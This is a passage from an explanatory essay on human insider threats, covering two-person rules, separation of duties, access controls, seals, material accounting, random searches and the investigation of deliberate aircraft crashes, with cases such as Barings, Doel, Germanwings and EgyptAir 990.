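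An employer who doubts that two people are enough can add a third. If each of two watchers independently stops 90 per cent of attempts, only 1 attempt in 100 gets past both, and the risk in the example drops to 0.3 in 100,000. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns against this kind of reasoning. He wrote it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued that extra guards can reduce security in three ways.

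Adding people as a safeguard can introduce a common-cause failure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) retells Sagan's comparison with aircraft engines in *How a System Backfires*. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but each engine could also catch fire and destroy the whole aircraft, so at some point another engine adds more danger than it removes. Similarly, an extra guard is another armed person who knows the defences. After death threats against Indira Gandhi, officials deployed more security staff at her residence, and one of the two men who killed her was a newly added guard.

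People also shirk when they know that others share the job. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because engineers had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the project. Norman, a specialist in how people use technology, suspects that having so many reviewers made the mistake more likely to go unnoticed. He may be right, though careful reviewers can also all miss a fault if they work from the same drawings. Two people who sign one form can be tempted to shirk in the same way, since each can assume that the other has checked.

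Overcompensation, Sagan's remaining mechanism, means taking more risks because a safeguard seems to allow it. Norman gives the examples of drivers who go faster when they wear seat belts and operators who run a machine past its first limit because they expect a second detector to catch any problem. A manager who trusts a two-person rule might likewise become less strict about hiring.

Norman adds that when a security measure gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated employees will bypass it, for instance by propping a locked door open with a waste basket. Under a two-person rule, they might sign for a partner who has gone to fetch a part. They mean no harm, but a malicious insider can exploit the habit.

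Bunn agreed that guards, unlike spare components, affect one another's performance. He was also concerned that longer shifts tire guards and that hurried hiring can weaken background checks. Interviews with guards suggested that both were happening at some American power plants after 2001. But extra guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to be hopelessly outgunned say they would run, and might stand and fight if there were more of them. A traitor also matters less in a large force. If three attackers face five guards and one guard is on their side, the defence is in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 guards should make little difference.

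Their disagreement over shirking comes down to an assumption in the arithmetic. Sagan supposed that one guard alone has a 75 per cent chance of doing the job, and that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's chance. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's chance by 0.85 for each extra guard. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, the two assumptions give these results:

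| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 2 | 84 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 3 | 83 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 4 | 76 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 6 | 0 per cent | 91 per cent |

Both versions favour two guards over one. They differ from the third guard on, and by the sixth, the guards are useless in Sagan's version but still close to their best in Bunn's. Bunn's version is more plausible for large guard forces, because many sites employ them and their managers evidently do not believe that everyone has stopped working. Sagan chose his numbers to illustrate a mechanism, and Bunn pointed out that there are no public data on how strong it is at any real site.

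Ghaffarzadegan tested the argument with a computer simulation of a country that keeps hiring guards until people feel safe. Infiltration by insiders made the policy backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration worse, while overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself. In the simulation, the capacity to supervise guards stays the same as their number grows, so each new recruit makes infiltration easier. The result therefore applies to organisations that hire faster than they can supervise, and gives no reason to expect a backfire in those that expand supervision as they hire.

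Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. He admitted that guards who know a test is under way are less likely to shirk. Mock attacks may therefore be better for measuring the benefits of having more guards than for measuring drawbacks such as shirking.

### Collusion and coercion

The pair calculation assumes that partners are matched at random, but conspirators choose one another. Bunn and Sagan report that conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database of insider cases. If every conspiracy had involved a pair of colleagues, that share would correspond to a correlation of about 0.18. The comparison is rough, because the database covers many kinds of workplace and includes only crimes that came to light. Still, it suggests that a correlation of 0.1 is not too high an assumption.

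In a survey of nuclear security experts across most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, most called a single insider a highly credible threat. None said the same of a group of insiders, and only a few thought a group even somewhat credible. Yet in 1998, according to Russia's security service, insiders at one of the country's largest nuclear weapons facilities conspired to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which might have been enough for a bomb. The service took credit for stopping them, so it had an interest in the story being believed, but an official of the atomic energy ministry also discussed the case.

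A two-person rule makes theft harder even for people who are willing to collude, because a thief has to approach a potential partner, who may report it. Managers can raise this risk by changing the pairs often and announcing them late, so that a thief cannot count on working with a particular friend. These changes make the work somewhat less efficient, since people who often work together learn to anticipate each other.

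Outsiders can coerce two people in one night, without the time and trust that recruitment takes. The Northern Bank's vault required two managers, so the gang that robbed it in 2004 went to two homes, with members dressed as policemen, and took hostages at both. If outsiders can find out who the two people are, they can defeat a two-person rule even when both are honest and have no connection to each other.

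Bunn and Sagan cite a study of major crimes which concluded that coercion of insiders often succeeds. To guard against this, a bank or nuclear site can require approval from someone the criminals cannot identify in advance, or fit a lock that nobody on the premises can open before a set time. More broadly, Bunn and Sagan advise designing defences against a small group of insiders working together, and employing people to think up ways such a group might succeed.

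### Separation of duties and Barings Bank

Because a second person cannot stand beside every trader, clerk or storekeeper, an employer can divide the work so that nobody can both carry out an act and conceal it. The second person can then work from the records, later and in another room. In a bank, for example, traders buy and sell, while separate settlement staff confirm each trade with the exchange, make the payments and keep the books.

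Barings, one of the oldest merchant banks in London, put Nick Leeson in charge of both its trading in Singapore and the office that settled the trades. In 1992 he opened an account numbered 88888, supposedly for correcting errors, and used it to hide losses while he reported profits. The clerks who might have questioned the account worked for him, and he had it left out of most of the reports to London.

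The bank's internal auditors warned in 1994 that Leeson had too much control and recommended dividing his duties. Barings had not effectively divided them when the Kobe earthquake of January 1995 drove down the Japanese stock market, on which he had bet heavily. By the end of February his losses had reached £827 million, more than the bank could survive. ING, a Dutch bank, bought Barings for £1, and a Singapore court sentenced Leeson to six and a half years in prison. He was a self-interested insider who was protecting his job and reputation and did not want to ruin the bank.

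Managers had ordinary reasons for the arrangement. The Singapore office was small, a second manager would have cost money, and Leeson seemed to be making a fortune. A settlement manager who did not answer to him would probably have found the account early, because somebody had to pay for its losses. Head office in London also had reason to ask questions, since it was sending Singapore hundreds of millions of pounds to support trades it believed carried almost no risk, but it accepted poor explanations. Separating duties works only if each person is willing to refuse the other, and few people at Barings wanted to challenge their most profitable trader.

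Separation of duties works best against theft and fraud, where the culprit needs time and concealment. It does little against someone who wants to wreck a machine quickly and doesn't mind being found out. Collusion also defeats it, as at Elektrokhimpribor, where the isotope thieves held posts in both production and finance.

### The two-person cockpit rule

On 27 March 2015, three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advised airlines to keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or to take equivalent measures. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant would usually come in. Airlines in the United States already did this. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, adopted the rule the same day, though its chief executive had just said no such change was necessary, according to Fortune's *In reversal, crash-hit Lufthansa agrees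 to two-crew in cockpit rule* (2015).

A flight attendant in the cockpit only partly serves the purpose of a two-person rule, because most attendants cannot fly an airliner or tell whether a change to the autopilot is harmless. The most useful thing an attendant can do is open the door. On the Germanwings flight, an attendant could have tried to let the captain in during the ten-minute descent, although the co-pilot might have used force to prevent it.

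Early in 2016 EASA consulted the industry on the two-person cockpit measure and received 3,784 replies from 56 countries. Pilots sent 86 per cent of them, so the agency also compiled a more balanced group of 268 replies from airlines, national authorities, trade associations, pilots, cabin crew and others. In this group, 165 respondents did not think the measure was effective and appropriate, 81 did, and 22 had no opinion, according to EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016). Across all replies, people who saw new risks most often mentioned harm to security, but also distraction in the cockpit, stress for cabin crew, and the lack of clear instructions for the attendant. The most common suggested alternative was better medical and psychological care for pilots, followed by changes to the procedures for locking and unlocking the door.

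The survey collected opinions, and EASA cautioned that the respondents might not be representative. Pilots may also have disliked a rule that treated them as suspects. Their security objection is still consistent with the pair calculation, since the rule gives many more people access to a cockpit while only one pilot is inside. In July 2016, EASA replaced its advice with a new bulletin that left each airline to assess the risks and decide for itself (EASA, 2016).

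German airlines dropped the rule in April 2017. Their trade association said a review had found no gain in security (DW, *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule*, 2017). It argued that the cockpit door was opening more often, which gave intruders more chances to get in (The Local, *Airlines to overturn two-person cockpit rule, two years after Germanwings crash*, 2017). Airlines had reinforced those doors after the 2001 hijackings. The airlines were therefore weighing one rare danger, a hijacker getting in, against another, a pilot locking a colleague out, without good figures for either.

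EASA reversed its position on 18 May 2026, when *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommended keeping two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. Citing experience in the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that had kept the rule, EASA judged that the rule's added risks did not outweigh the risk of a pilot being locked out. The bulletin contains no figures to support the comparison, and EASA accepts that both pilot incapacity and deliberate acts remain very unlikely.

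The main aim of having an attendant in the cockpit when one pilot leaves is now to deal with illness. In 2024 the co-pilot of a Lufthansa airliner lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit, and the aircraft flew for about ten minutes with nobody in control. The 1% rule relies on a second pilot who can take over, and for those minutes there was none. If the pilot inside is unconscious, an emergency code can open the door after a short delay, so an attendant mainly saves time. A conscious pilot can keep the door locked despite the code, and then the attendant may be the only person able to let the other pilot in.

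The new recommendation addresses some of the complaints from 2016. Airlines should train the attendants, choose people with more than a year's experience, keep senior cabin crew in the cabin, and keep the swap at the door quick. The attendant operates the door, raises the alarm in an emergency and must not sit in a pilot's seat. EASA's minimum list of duties covers an incapacitated pilot but does not mention one who means harm. The advice is not binding, and national authorities may accept other measures if an airline shows they are as safe. It does not apply to aircraft without a spare cockpit seat or to flights with fewer than two cabin crew.

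The rule also applies only while one pilot is out of the cockpit. Free Press Journal's *EgyptAir And Germanwings Crashes Exposed Cockpit Risk* (2026) reports that in October 2026 investigators were looking into an allegation that a flydubai co-pilot had attacked his captain during a flight. If one pilot attacks the other while both are at the controls, the two-person requirement is already met, and the aircraft's safety depends on whether the loyal pilot can stop the attacker.

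## Limiting access and checking seals, stocks and records

Managers can also limit what each employee can reach and regularly check whether anything is missing or altered. These measures apply to every employee, honest or not, and do not require anyone to judge an employee's character or notice a change in it. According to Camp and Williams, current practice at nuclear sites is largely to reduce the number of people with authorised access and make it as hard as possible for any of them to act on a malicious intention. How well this works depends on the quality of the locks, measurements and records, and on how much insiders know about their weak points.

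### Access only to what a task needs

The usual principle is to give people access only to the places, materials and information that their current task requires, and to remove it when the task ends. Nuclear power plants apply this principle with zones. A fence and a search at the gate protect the whole site, and fewer people may enter the vital areas inside it. Sharif Mobley could not enter the vital areas alone at any of his five plants, even though his remarks about holy war apparently went unreported and his managers did not know his opinions.

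Most insiders use the access they already have. In seven of the ten espionage cases that Camp and Williams studied, the spies took secrets they received in their normal duties. The other three tried to see more than their jobs required, which drew the attention of colleagues and investigators. Most of the thieves and saboteurs in the seven nuclear cases also relied on their everyday access. These samples are small, and the researchers chose the spies for the lessons they offered, but the pattern suggests that narrow access reduces the harm someone can do while appearing to work normally and forces anyone who wants more to behave conspicuously. The pattern also means that an employer who looks only for unusual behaviour will miss a theft that looks like ordinary work.

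Access limits are more useful when there are records of who went where. Glenn Souther, a US Navy reservist who spied for the Soviet Union in the 1980s, worked at a Top Secret facility that kept no record of when staff came and went. He went in at unusual hours, when his colleagues were less likely to notice what he was doing.

Employers must also withdraw access promptly. More than half of the computer saboteurs in the Secret Service's study had already left the organisation when they attacked. Closing their accounts would have stopped some of them, but Bunn and Sagan point out that such insiders often created routes into the system that their employers did not know about.

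Staff may also bypass restrictions that slow them down. A 2001 report by American government auditors includes a photograph of a security door that staff at a Russian nuclear site had left propped wide open on the day of the auditors' visit. Roger Johnston, a specialist in testing security devices, estimates that at least 30 per cent of the security rules in any large organisation are useless or harmful, though this figure is an expert's guess. Bunn and Sagan sensibly conclude that managers should find and abolish such rules, because employees who ignore a senseless rule may go on to ignore others.

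### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Soldiers who guard or transport a nuclear weapon have to be near it, so the armed services cannot protect it by keeping them away. The United States therefore fits many of its weapons with coded locks called permissive action links. Without the right code, the people holding the weapon cannot arm it, and later versions of the lock disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered the first of these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed in Europe, partly because members of Congress had found allied aircraft carrying American bombs under very little American control.

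The lock prevents a soldier who steals a weapon from using it without a code, which is held at a distant headquarters that does not have the weapon. It does not protect against someone with the authority to release the codes, and it does not stop a thief from damaging a weapon or taking it apart for its material.

The value of a coded lock also depends on the people who set the code. Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the 1970s, later claimed that the Air Force had set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, because commanders worried more about being unable to launch than about an unauthorised launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the locks gave no protection against an unauthorised launch during those years.

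### Koeberg, San Onofre and Doel

Public records of sabotage at three nuclear plants show what access limits and inspections did in practice. Access control failed at Koeberg in South Africa. Rodney Wilkinson stole the plant's blueprints while working there as a temporary contractor and took them to the African National Congress (ANC), which encouraged him to carry out an attack himself and trained him for it. The plant then gave him a second temporary job without a background check. According to Camp and Williams, it had also failed to act on an assessment of the threat. The explosions in December 1982 released no radioactivity because the plant had not begun operating. The ANC claimed responsibility immediately, and South Africa gave Wilkinson an amnesty after apartheid ended.

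The apparent sabotage at San Onofre in California had no such consequences. The plant was shut down when staff found engine coolant in an emergency generator's oil in 2012. Bunn and Sagan write that the generator would have failed if the plant had lost its outside power supply. Inspections are meant to find such problems before the equipment is needed, as happened here. Access control did not prevent the incident, which Bunn and Sagan still described only as apparent sabotage two years later.

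The sabotage at Doel in Belgium was far more expensive. On 5 August 2014 someone deliberately drained the lubricating oil from the Doel 4 reactor's steam turbine, which is outside the nuclear part of the plant. The reactor shut down automatically. Within a week Belgian regulators thought a worker had probably done it on purpose, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). The turbine was badly damaged and the reactor stayed off until the end of the year, which severely strained Belgium's electricity supply. BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, puts the cost of repairs and lost production at nearly €140 million.

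The safety systems worked well at Doel, but the access records did not lead to the culprit because too many people could have been at the scene. According to BRF, the plant had not systematically matched employees' access rights to their jobs, and the area had too few cameras. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that investigators concluded the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be there. They also found other suspicious acts, including locks filled with glue. After the sabotage, the plant began requiring that at least two people enter strategic areas together.

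More than five years later, prosecutors published a composite portrait of a suspect and police asked the public for help, according to The Brussels Times' *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*. The investigating magistrate ended his inquiry after seven years without charging anyone. He had raised objections against certain people, and federal prosecutors had to decide whether these justified a trial. On the tenth anniversary, BRF reported that the authorities had closed the file in 2022 and that the case remained unsolved.

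The motive is also unknown. Federal prosecutors took over the case because of a possible link to terrorism, but investigators also considered whether a resentful employee was responsible. In a book published for the anniversary, the energy specialist Alex Polfliet, who has been active in environmental organisations all his life, argues that the plant had a serious security problem. He cites two earlier attempts to sabotage pumps, two employees who left for Syria in 2012 to join Islamic State, and the dismissal of a reported 60 workers on security grounds after the incident. These facts are worrying, but as BRF observes, they don't prove anything about the turbine, and nobody claimed responsibility. If only a few people could have entered the area, investigators might have settled the question by checking each of them.

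Access limits therefore matter after an act as well as before it. The IAEA expects an insider who wants to escape punishment to worry more about being identified than about the act being detected. The damage at Doel was obvious at once, but whoever caused it is still unidentified more than a decade later.

### What a seal can show

A seal is a tag, wire or strip that should show damage if someone opens the container or door it is attached to, but it does not stop them from opening it. Its purpose is to save work, because an inspector who finds an intact seal on a drum of uranium can assume that the contents have not changed and need not measure them again.

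Johnston tested this assumption in a 2001 study of 120 types of seal in common commercial and government use. His team could defeat all 120 without the usual inspections revealing it. Bunn and Sagan, citing the study, report that defeating a seal took about five minutes on average. Some of the sophisticated fibre-optic seals in the sample did worse than simpler ones when used as they are in the field.

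The result depends on how people normally inspect the seals as well as on the seals themselves, so better training and closer examination might reveal some of the tampering. The study also shows what specialists can do, not how often thieves do it. But the result still matters to managers, because an insider at a storage site may have months to study the seals and can see how carelessly colleagues check them. An intact seal is some evidence that nobody has touched the contents, and staff can find out how good that evidence is at their site by opening and measuring a random sample of sealed containers.

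### Small thefts and measurement error

Nuclear plants keep accounts of their material in much the same way as a shop keeps accounts of its stock. At the end of each period, staff compare what they should have with what they measure:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that processes uranium as powder or liquid cannot count its stock, so it has to weigh and sample it. Every measurement has some error, and some material sticks to pipes and filters. The measured stock therefore almost never matches the records exactly, even when nobody has stolen anything, and the plant has to choose how large a difference should set off an investigation.

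Suppose a plant processes 100 kilograms of uranium a month and empties its equipment at the end of each month. The monthly balance has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.3 kilograms. Managers investigate when the missing amount exceeds 0.9 kilograms, three times the typical error, so they get a false alarm only about once in 60 years. A thief's 50 grams a month is far below that threshold. After 30 months he has 1.5 kilograms, the amount that Leonid Smirnov took from the Luch facility.

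Adding the months together has limited benefit, because the errors add up too. If the errors in different months are unrelated, the typical error of the total grows with the square root of the number of months.

| Months | Total stolen | Typical error of the total | Amount that starts an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 kg | 0.3 kg | 0.9 kg |
| 30 | 1.5 kg | 1.6 kg | 4.9 kg |
| 120 | 6.0 kg | 3.3 kg | 9.9 kg |
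| 324 | 16.2 kg | 5.4 kg | 16.2 kg |

The stolen total does not reach the alarm level for 27 years. A lower threshold would not solve the problem. If managers investigated every month in which more than 0.3 kilograms seemed to be missing, they would get alarms in 16 per cent of months without a thief and 20 per cent of months with one. They could hardly tell the two apart and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously.

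Halving the measurement error cuts the 27 years to just under seven. But the example assumes that errors are as likely to be high as low, which makes theft easier to detect. If a scale always reads slightly high, the total error grows as steadily as the total stolen, and adding up more months of measurements will not separate the two.

The numbers are invented, but the problem occurred at the Luch facility, which did not know that any uranium was missing. Camp and Williams report that police arrested Smirnov only through a chance encounter involving stolen batteries. A balance can also be correct when material has been replaced, as at Elektrokhimpribor, where the thieves replaced the solution they took with water.

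Paper records are reliable only if the people who write them are honest. The director of a radioisotope factory at Mayak, another Russian nuclear site, ordered his staff to falsify customs forms to disguise a valuable isotope as a different one. Customs officers discovered the fraud because the radiation from the shipments did not match the forms. The director could give orders to everyone who prepared the paperwork, but he did not control the customs officers or their instruments.

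### Searches and the arithmetic of deterrence

A search at the exit avoids measurement error because it looks for the stolen item itself. At Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, a technician named Alex Maestas tried to leave with a 50-gram piece of gold contaminated with plutonium. The gold set off a radiation detector at the door, and staff held him until the authorities came. This is the only one of the seven nuclear cases in which Camp and Williams found that a protective measure had clearly succeeded.

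Detectors can also miss things. Bunn and Sagan describe a manufacturer that was sure its detector would find a radioactive sample. At a meeting, it gave the sample to a security expert from Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, who carried it through undetected three times out of five.

Searching everybody every day is slow and expensive, so many employers search people at random. Whether this deters a thief depends on what the theft is worth, what the punishment costs, and how likely a search is. Call the value of the violation *b*, the penalty *F* and the chance of inspection *p*, and assume that an inspection always discovers the violation. The thief gains *b* if nobody inspects him and loses *F* if somebody does, so on average he can expect

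(1 − *p*)*b* − *pF*.

This is negative, and the theft a bad bet, when

*p* > *b* / (*b* + *F*).

If a technician could sell some stolen material for $5,000 and would lose $45,000 in wages and fines if caught, the employer needs to inspect more than 10 per cent of the time (5,000 ÷ 50,000) to deter the theft. If wages collapse and the loss falls to $15,000, the required rate rises to 25 per cent. Something like this may have happened in Russia in the early 1990s, when three of the financially motivated insiders in Camp and Williams's sample stole after their pay had fallen. Only a rate above 99 per cent would deter a thief whose foreign buyer offered $5 million. It therefore makes sense to search everyone who leaves a vault of weapons-usable uranium, even if occasional searches are enough for the rest of the site.

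An inspection that misses some violations has to be more frequent to have the same effect as a perfect one. If it finds only two violations in five, as in the Livermore expert's test, the required rate rises from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. Five attempts are too few to establish how good that detector was. If even a perfect inspection would be needed more than 40 per cent of the time, one that finds only two violations in five cannot deter the thief, however often it takes place.

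Random searches are particularly useful against the small repeated thefts that stock measurements miss. If a thief has a 10 per cent chance of being searched at each theft, the chance of avoiding a search is 90 per cent for one theft but only 4 per cent over 30 thefts. If each search finds the material only two times in five, the chance of stealing 30 times without being caught is about 29 per cent.

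The formula assumes that the thief weighs gains against losses, knows roughly how often inspections happen, and cares about the penalty. For someone who expects to die in the act, the penalty *F* is zero, so the inspection rate needed to deter them is 100 per cent. A search can still physically stop such a person, but only if it takes place before the act, for instance at the entrance.

### Insiders who know the checks

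A random search works only if employees can't predict it. In the mid-2000s Matthew Bunn visited a Russian institute where staff leaving the vault had to pass an American radiation detector and a less sensitive Russian one. On Thursdays a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off for the day. Bunn and Sagan point out that everyone who worked there knew Thursday was the best day for a theft.

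Frequent false alarms give insiders the same opportunity. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and spent some time hammering on a building that held weapons-grade uranium. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. The protesters, as outsiders, could not have counted on these failures, but a guard planning a theft or sabotage could have.

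Some guards at the same site had earlier cheated on security tests. The Energy Department's inspector general found in 2004 that managers at the security contractor, Wackenhut, had told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target and how many attackers there would be. The company received ratings of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses. The managers were self-interested insiders, and because of their cheating the government did not know how well the guards could defend the site.

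Robert Hanssen had a much better view of the checks on him. He worked in counter-intelligence at the FBI, the office meant to catch spies, while he sold secrets to Moscow. He could search the bureau's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and he changed how he contacted the Russians whenever he thought he was close to being caught. He also avoided job changes that would have required a polygraph test. The FBI arrested him in 2001, and he pleaded guilty to fifteen counts of espionage. A Justice Department review listed several motives, including money, a wish to show that he was clever, and a belief that he could get away with it. In the inspection formula, each search that returned nothing lowered his own estimate of the chance of being caught.

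The ordinary access principle does not easily solve this problem, because someone whose job is to find spies needs to see a great deal about investigations, though not a file on himself. The FBI could have hidden such files from their subjects and had somebody outside Hanssen's office review the log of searches. An innocent employee might also look up his own name out of curiosity, so such a search would justify a few questions but not an accusation. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially strong reviews of the people who know most about an organisation's defences. They also quote Johnston's maxim that an assessment which finds few or no weaknesses is worthless.

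### The cockpit door

Airlines adopted reinforced cockpit doors after the 2001 hijackings to limit access to the cockpit and protect it from threats in the cabin. The doors also keep out people who could help when the threat is inside the cockpit.

On 29 November 2013, LAM Flight 470, a Mozambican airliner flying from Maputo to Luanda, crashed in northern Namibia, killing all 33 people on board. Investigators concluded from the flight recorders that the captain, alone in the cockpit after the co-pilot left for the toilet, had set the autopilot to descend to the ground. The cockpit recorder had picked up repeated banging on the door. Mozambique's aviation authority announced the main findings that December, fifteen months before the Germanwings crash, but European regulators advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit only after the second crash.

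Although the door had kept the Germanwings captain out, the BEA did not recommend redesigning it. Hijackers were still a threat, and the investigators did not think a lock could protect equally well against people on both sides. If the cabin crew had a code that always worked, a hijacker could force one of them to reveal it, much as the Northern Bank robbers forced two managers to open a vault. If controllers on the ground could unlock the door, they would become insiders too, and an attacker might break into the system they used.

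The BEA's decision is reasonable as long as airlines have another protection against the person inside. The BEA relied mainly on finding and treating ill pilots before they fly, but that does not help with a healthy pilot who intends to crash. Against such a pilot, the two-person cockpit rule is a better safeguard than a weaker lock, because it leaves the lock as strong as before.

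## Telling intended harm from accident

Screening, two-person rules and locks operate before or during a harmful act. After a crash or an unexplained death, investigators have to find out whether anyone intended it, because a broken part calls for repair, a mistake for better training and a murder for prosecution. If they get it wrong, the real cause can remain.

### Inquiries that do not assign blame

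Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international agreement on civil aviation, air accident investigators work only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Pilots, mechanics and controllers talk more openly to investigators who are not building a case against them, so the rules keep the accident inquiry separate from any criminal one and restrict the use of cockpit recordings.

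If the evidence points to a deliberate act, Annex 13 requires the lead investigator to tell the security authorities at once. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps the lead unless the Attorney General, after consulting its chair, decides that the crash may have been a deliberate crime, in which case the FBI takes over. In France, the criminal and safety inquiries run side by side. A prosecutor announced two days after the Germanwings crash that the co-pilot had brought the aircraft down on purpose, and the BEA published its final report almost a year later. British police and health bodies have an agreement for hospital deaths, *Investigating healthcare incidents where suspected criminal activity may have contributed to death*. It applies when several of them need to investigate at once and there is reasonable suspicion that a member of staff committed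 a crime.

A pilot who dies in a crash never stands trial, so the accident investigators' wording often becomes the closest thing to a verdict. Because nobody cross-examines the investigators' experts and no lawyer represents the pilot, some investigators describe what the pilot did without saying why.

### Where just culture draws its line

Just culture covers only honest mistakes, so someone has to decide whether an act was one. A 2014 European Union regulation on reporting aviation incidents protects actions and decisions that fit a person's training and experience, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

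The psychologist James Reason proposed a series of questions for telling intended harm from accident in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). An investigator first asks whether the person meant to do what they did and whether they meant the result. If both answers are yes, the act is sabotage or something similar, and just culture does not cover it. Otherwise the investigator asks whether the person had taken drugs or alcohol, whether they knowingly broke a workable rule, and whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same thing. If a colleague might have, punishing the individual achieves little, because the next person in the job can make the same mistake.

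These questions work in ordinary cases, where the person is alive and agrees about what they did. In a disputed death, nobody can answer the questions about intention, and the others help little. Hardly any pilot would switch off both engines just after take-off, by mistake or on purpose, so imagining a colleague in the same seat does not show which it was. Yet in 1987 the captain of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 shut down both engines by mistake soon after leaving Los Angeles, because he had reached for the wrong controls. He restarted them over the ocean and survived, so he could explain what had happened.

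The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that who draws the line matters more than where they draw it. Airlines, aircraft makers, governments and bereaved families all have a stake in whether a dead pilot meant to crash.

### SilkAir 185 and EgyptAir 990

On 19 December 1997, a SilkAir Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore dived from 35,000 feet into a river in Sumatra, killing all 104 people on board. The cockpit voice recorder had stopped several minutes before the dive and the flight data recorder shortly before it. Indonesian investigators reported in December 2000 that they could not determine the cause, because they had no recording of the dive and the impact had destroyed most of the aircraft.

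The NTSB took part because the aircraft was American-made, and it disagreed. It noted that the horizontal tail was set to push the nose down as far as the pilots' electric controls allowed. In simulations, no mechanical failure matched the path on radar, and the results suggested that a pilot who tried to recover could have done so. The voice recorder had stopped just after the captain spoke of leaving the cockpit, and its circuit breaker was behind his seat. The NTSB concluded that someone, most probably the captain, had intentionally flown the aircraft down. He had lost a lot of money trading shares, and the airline had disciplined him that year.

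Singapore's police, however, found no evidence that he was suicidal or had a motive. A mechanical fault was also a serious possibility, since the NTSB had blamed a jammed rudder valve for two earlier crashes of the same type of aircraft. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury found the valve's manufacturer responsible for the SilkAir crash and awarded three families about $44 million. The jurors never heard the NTSB's conclusion, which was some of the most important evidence, because American law keeps the agency's reports out of lawsuits for damages to stop lawyers from using its inquiries as a tool.

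Indonesia's finding and the NTSB's are more similar than they seem, because neither identified a fault. The Indonesian investigators would not infer intent from the lack of a fault, whereas the NTSB thought it had ruled out enough alternatives to do so. That inference depends on how complete the list of alternatives was, and neither recorder captured the dive, so nobody could check the inference against it.

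Investigators had much better evidence about EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 that crashed into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999 on its way from New York to Cairo. All 217 people on board died. The captain had left the cockpit, and the relief first officer was alone at the controls when the autopilot disconnected. He said quietly in Arabic, "I rely on God", and repeated it many times as the throttles moved back and the nose went down. The captain returned and asked what was happening. The fuel switches then moved to cutoff. The two halves of the elevator, the control surface that raises and lowers the nose, moved in opposite directions, which could happen if one pilot was pulling and the other pushing.

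The Egyptian authorities proposed that a double failure in the elevator mechanism had forced the plane's nose down. They argued that the first officer was struggling with a fault, that a religious Egyptian would naturally say those words in an emergency, and that a man close to retirement had no reason to kill himself. The NTSB tested the proposed failures and found that they did not produce the recorded movements. It also thought the first officer's calm repetition of the words and his lack of response to the captain did not fit a pilot surprised by a fault.

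American officials came close to handing the EgyptAir 990 case to the FBI within weeks, but Egypt objected and the NTSB kept it. The NTSB's 2002 report attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs and said it had not determined the reason for them, though people often cite the case as a proven suicide. The evidence that he moved the controls is strong, because the data recorder captured the movements and the rival explanation failed its tests. The evidence about his purpose is weaker, and Annex 13 did not require the NTSB to determine it.

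Both governments had interests in the EgyptAir case, since Egypt owned the airline and the United States had certified the aircraft and was home to its manufacturer. Indonesia had less reason to protect anyone in the SilkAir case, so national pride is a poor explanation of its caution.

### China Eastern 5735

On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737 fell from cruising height into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China leads the investigation, but the US NTSB analysed the flight data recorder and released its findings in early May 2026 after a freedom of information request. According to *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the fuel switches for both engines moved from run to cutoff at the same time at 29,000 feet, and the engines then slowed. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it.

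The NTSB found no safety problem with the aircraft, and Chinese investigators had earlier reported no fault in its systems or structure. AVweb's *NTSB Data Points To Fuel Cutoff In Deadly China Eastern 737 Crash* reports that the NTSB did not assign a cause, leaving that to the Chinese authorities. But David Soucie, an aviation safety analyst interviewed for Regan (2026), *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, reasoned that a crew who had cut the fuel by mistake would have switched it back on, and the data contain no sign that anyone did.

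His argument has a gap, because the data recorder lost power at about 26,000 feet, after the aircraft had fallen only some 3,000 feet, and so could not have captured a later attempt to restart the engines. The data also don't show who moved the switches. The cockpit voice recorder may hold the answer, because it has a battery and can run for at least ten minutes after the generators fail (Hindustan Times, *China's 2022 plane crash detail brings lens back on fuel switch*, 2026). Chinese authorities have not published its contents. In March 2026 they gave no update on the anniversary for the second year running, and by May they had published no final report. Somebody probably moved the switches on purpose, but no inquiry has found that anyone meant to crash the aircraft.

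### Air India 171

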